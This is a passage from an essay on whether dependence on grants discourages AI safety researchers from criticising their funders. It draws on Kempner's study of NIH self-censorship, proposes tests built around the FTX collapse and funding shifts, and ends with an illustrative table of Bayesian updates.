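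Neither story is about AI safety, and a form posted on a forum reaches only that forum's readers. A better survey, which anyone could run, would give each person four equally severe criticisms, aimed at a funder, an employer, a colleague and an AI company. It would ask which they would sign, who would object, and what that person could do to them. Without the last two questions, researchers would count Šimčikas's case as ordinary trouble at work and miss the possibility that his managers were worried about a funder.

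### A chill that somebody measured

The sociologist Joanna Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied American scientists whose federal grants politicians had attacked. In July 2003 a congressman proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for research on sexual behaviour, and lost by two votes. That October, members of Congress questioned NIH's director about ten grants. A committee staffer then sent NIH the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers, which a conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written. NIH reviewed every grant on the list, defended them all as scientifically sound, and cancelled none.

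Kempner began by interviewing 30 of the scientists, whom she chose at random within groups so that she would hear from people of different seniority and degrees of involvement. She used what they told her to write a survey, and sent it to all 162 people whose grants were in the dispute. In 2006, 82 of them (51%) completed it. She counted a change as self-censorship only if the scientist attributed it to the controversy. These were the main results:

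| What scientists reported | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect | 71% |
| Felt nervous, fearful or even "paranoid" about the political environment | 54% |
| Removed "red flag" words from later NIH proposals | 51% |
| Thought their own chances of NIH funding had fallen | 34% |
| Became more likely to look for money outside NIH | 25% |
| Dropped a study or chose not to renew one | 17% |
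| Reframed studies to make them less sensitive | 7% |

Four scientists also changed their careers. Two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country, and one gave up academic research.

Many were anxious, but only a third thought their own funding was at risk. Kempner explains that they relied on self-censorship to protect it. One said that they no longer studied sex workers but "women at risk". NIH project officers often recommended such changes. All but eight of the 82 had already sent NIH another proposal, because only federal grants could pay for the large projects they wanted to run. NIH sided with the scientists and punished none of them, but they still changed what they wrote and sometimes what they studied.

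Kempner acknowledged that the scientists were recalling events from two or three years before, and that she had no proof the controversy caused the changes. Three people declined to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data, while eight were eager to talk, so the sample could lean either way. Even so, the responses set a minimum for the share of scientists who dropped or did not renew a study. About 14 of the 82 respondents did, which would be about 9% of all 162 if none of the 80 people who didn't answer had done so. If all of them had, the share would be 58%.

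Kempner's study concerns politicians and research topics, so its percentages don't apply to AI safety grantees who might criticize a funder, but its method would. She had a complete list of the people affected, a date on which the threat began, and questions about specific things they had done. In AI safety, a researcher could use Coefficient's database to list grantees and ask whether they had cut a passage about the funder, abandoned a draft or declined to sign a letter, and why. If 17% had abandoned a critique because they feared losing money, that would be far stronger evidence than the testimony of people who came together because they were unhappy.

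Comparing dependent grantees with secure ones may not be a good test of chilling, because Kempner found no obvious difference in tenure or seniority between the scientists who censored themselves and those whom the attack emboldened. That may be because her sample was small, or because a permanent job gives people less courage than one would expect.

### When the money stops or new money arrives

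If fear of losing grants keeps people from criticizing their funder, they should criticize it more once they no longer need its money. Anyone could test this by taking names from a public grants database and comparing what each person published before and after they stopped relying on the funder. The main confounder is resentment, because losing a grant gives people a new reason to complain. The best people to study are therefore those who stopped for unrelated reasons, such as taking a university job, and the most useful criticism is about things that happened while they still had the grant.

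Sudden changes in funding make it possible to do this with whole groups. If fear was the main cause of silence, people who had hoped for money from the FTX Future Fund should have felt free to criticize Bankman-Fried after it collapsed in November 2022. Grantees should also have become more careful about criticizing Open Philanthropy, because they had lost their main alternative to it. Moskovitz later wrote that FTX's arrival had felt like the beginning of a field with several funders.

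Bankman-Fried was widely criticized after FTX collapsed, but a fraud on that scale would have produced such criticism anyway. The evidence on Open Philanthropy is mixed. *Doing EA Better* and *Criticism Thread*, both anonymous, appeared within a few months of the collapse. But a named author's attack on Open Philanthropy's neglect of animal welfare, published a year after the collapse, was more popular than the pre-collapse critique of its criminal justice grants. No published count compares named with anonymous criticism of Open Philanthropy before and after November 2022. Such a count would also have to allow for general discontent. By the following winter, 46% of respondents to a Rethink Priorities survey wanted more reform in effective altruism, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

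Fear of losing FTX grants cannot explain why many senior people said little about FTX even after it had no money to give. According to one forum post's title, "the relative silence on FTX/SBF is likely the result of" legal advice. Lawyers almost always tell clients not to discuss facts that may end up in court, even with friends and family. One person who did speak described a different fear. They recounted complaints about Bankman-Fried from 2018, when friends of theirs had worked at his trading firm, and said they had not raised them sooner because they were afraid of making powerful enemies in the effective altruism community. They were still afraid after his downfall. Former employees disputed parts of the account, but the fear it describes was of influential people in general, not only of a donor.

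Good Ventures' withdrawal from several sub-causes in June 2024 is a cleaner test because it affected some grantees and not others. If grantees had been quiet out of fear, those who lost funding should criticize the foundation much more than before, while those who kept it should stay as quiet or become quieter. If they had been quiet because they agreed with the foundation, little should change beyond complaints about the withdrawal itself. The announcement drew 143 comments. Habryka's complaint about Lightspeed Grants is the sort of older grievance that a fearful grantee would have withheld, but Moskovitz already knew his opinions, so he is a poor guide to how quieter grantees behave.

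The comments are also weak evidence of how much people were saying in private. One commenter had never seen anyone except Habryka express frustration with Moskovitz. Another, writing from a grantee's point of view, had heard "so much frustration & disappointment" about Open Philanthropy over the years, along with a lot of praise. Both may be right, since the first was talking about the donor and the second about the grantmaker. Nobody has published a comparison of what the dropped and retained groups wrote before and after the cuts. That would be hard to do well without a public list of the dropped grantees, and some of them may have stayed polite in the hope that the foundation would come back, as it partly did in October 2025.

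The growth of other funders in 2026 ought to have the opposite effect from the FTX collapse, because grantees with more places to go have less to lose by annoying Coefficient. If fear keeps them quiet, named criticism of Coefficient from its grantees should increase. If the reason is agreement or conflict avoidance, it should stay the same, since the new money doesn't change anyone's opinions or friendships. If the reason is selection, new criticism should come from people who could not get money before, with little change among Coefficient's existing grantees.

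No one has measured this yet, and 2026 may be too early, since most of the new money is hard to apply for. A rise in criticism of Coefficient would mean little by itself, because AI is changing fast enough to give people more to argue about. An observer could allow for this by tracking what the same grantees write about other targets. Suppose they published 10 critiques of Coefficient and 100 of AI companies in 2025, then 30 and 150 in 2027. Criticism of Coefficient would have tripled while criticism of companies rose by half, so criticism of Coefficient would have doubled relative to criticism of companies (3/1.5). If both had risen by half, the new funders would have made no visible difference.

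### How far each finding should move an estimate

The table shows how someone with no opinion, who gives the strong chilling claim a probability of 50%, might revise that estimate after learning one thing at a time. All the inputs are illustrative, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

| Finding | Chance if the strong claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
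|---|---|---|---|---|
| The funder says it welcomes criticism | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 49% |
| The funder pays prizes to critics | 40% | 45% | 0.89 | 47% |
| Critics get renewals at the normal rate | 30% | 80% | 0.38 | 27% |
| Critics get far fewer renewals than similar grantees | 45% | 5% | 9 | 90% |
| The renewal data are unclear | 25% | 15% | 1.7 | 63% |

Together, the welcome and the prizes would lower her estimate only from 50% to about 46%. Prizes are weak evidence partly because a funder that hears little criticism has more reason to pay for some.

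Renewal data could raise her estimate to 90% or lower it to 27%. Evidence that a funder punishes critics would be stronger than evidence that it doesn't, because punishment would both justify the fear and help explain it, whereas people may be afraid by mistake even if critics get renewals at the normal rate. She puts the chance of seeing normal renewals at 30% if fear is widespread, which assumes that such fear usually has some basis in how the funder behaves. If she thought fear spread mostly through rumour, she might put that chance at 60%, and normal renewals would lower her estimate only to 43%.

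She could learn more by also finding out what people say once they no longer need grants. Suppose she thinks the chance that they would criticize their old funder no more than before is 30% if the strong claim is true and 85% if it is false. Finding no increase in criticism would multiply her odds on the strong claim by another 0.35 and, together with normal renewals, bring her estimate down to about 12%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two findings are independent, but they may not be, because studies of renewals and of former grantees would both leave out anyone who was too frightened of a funder to apply.
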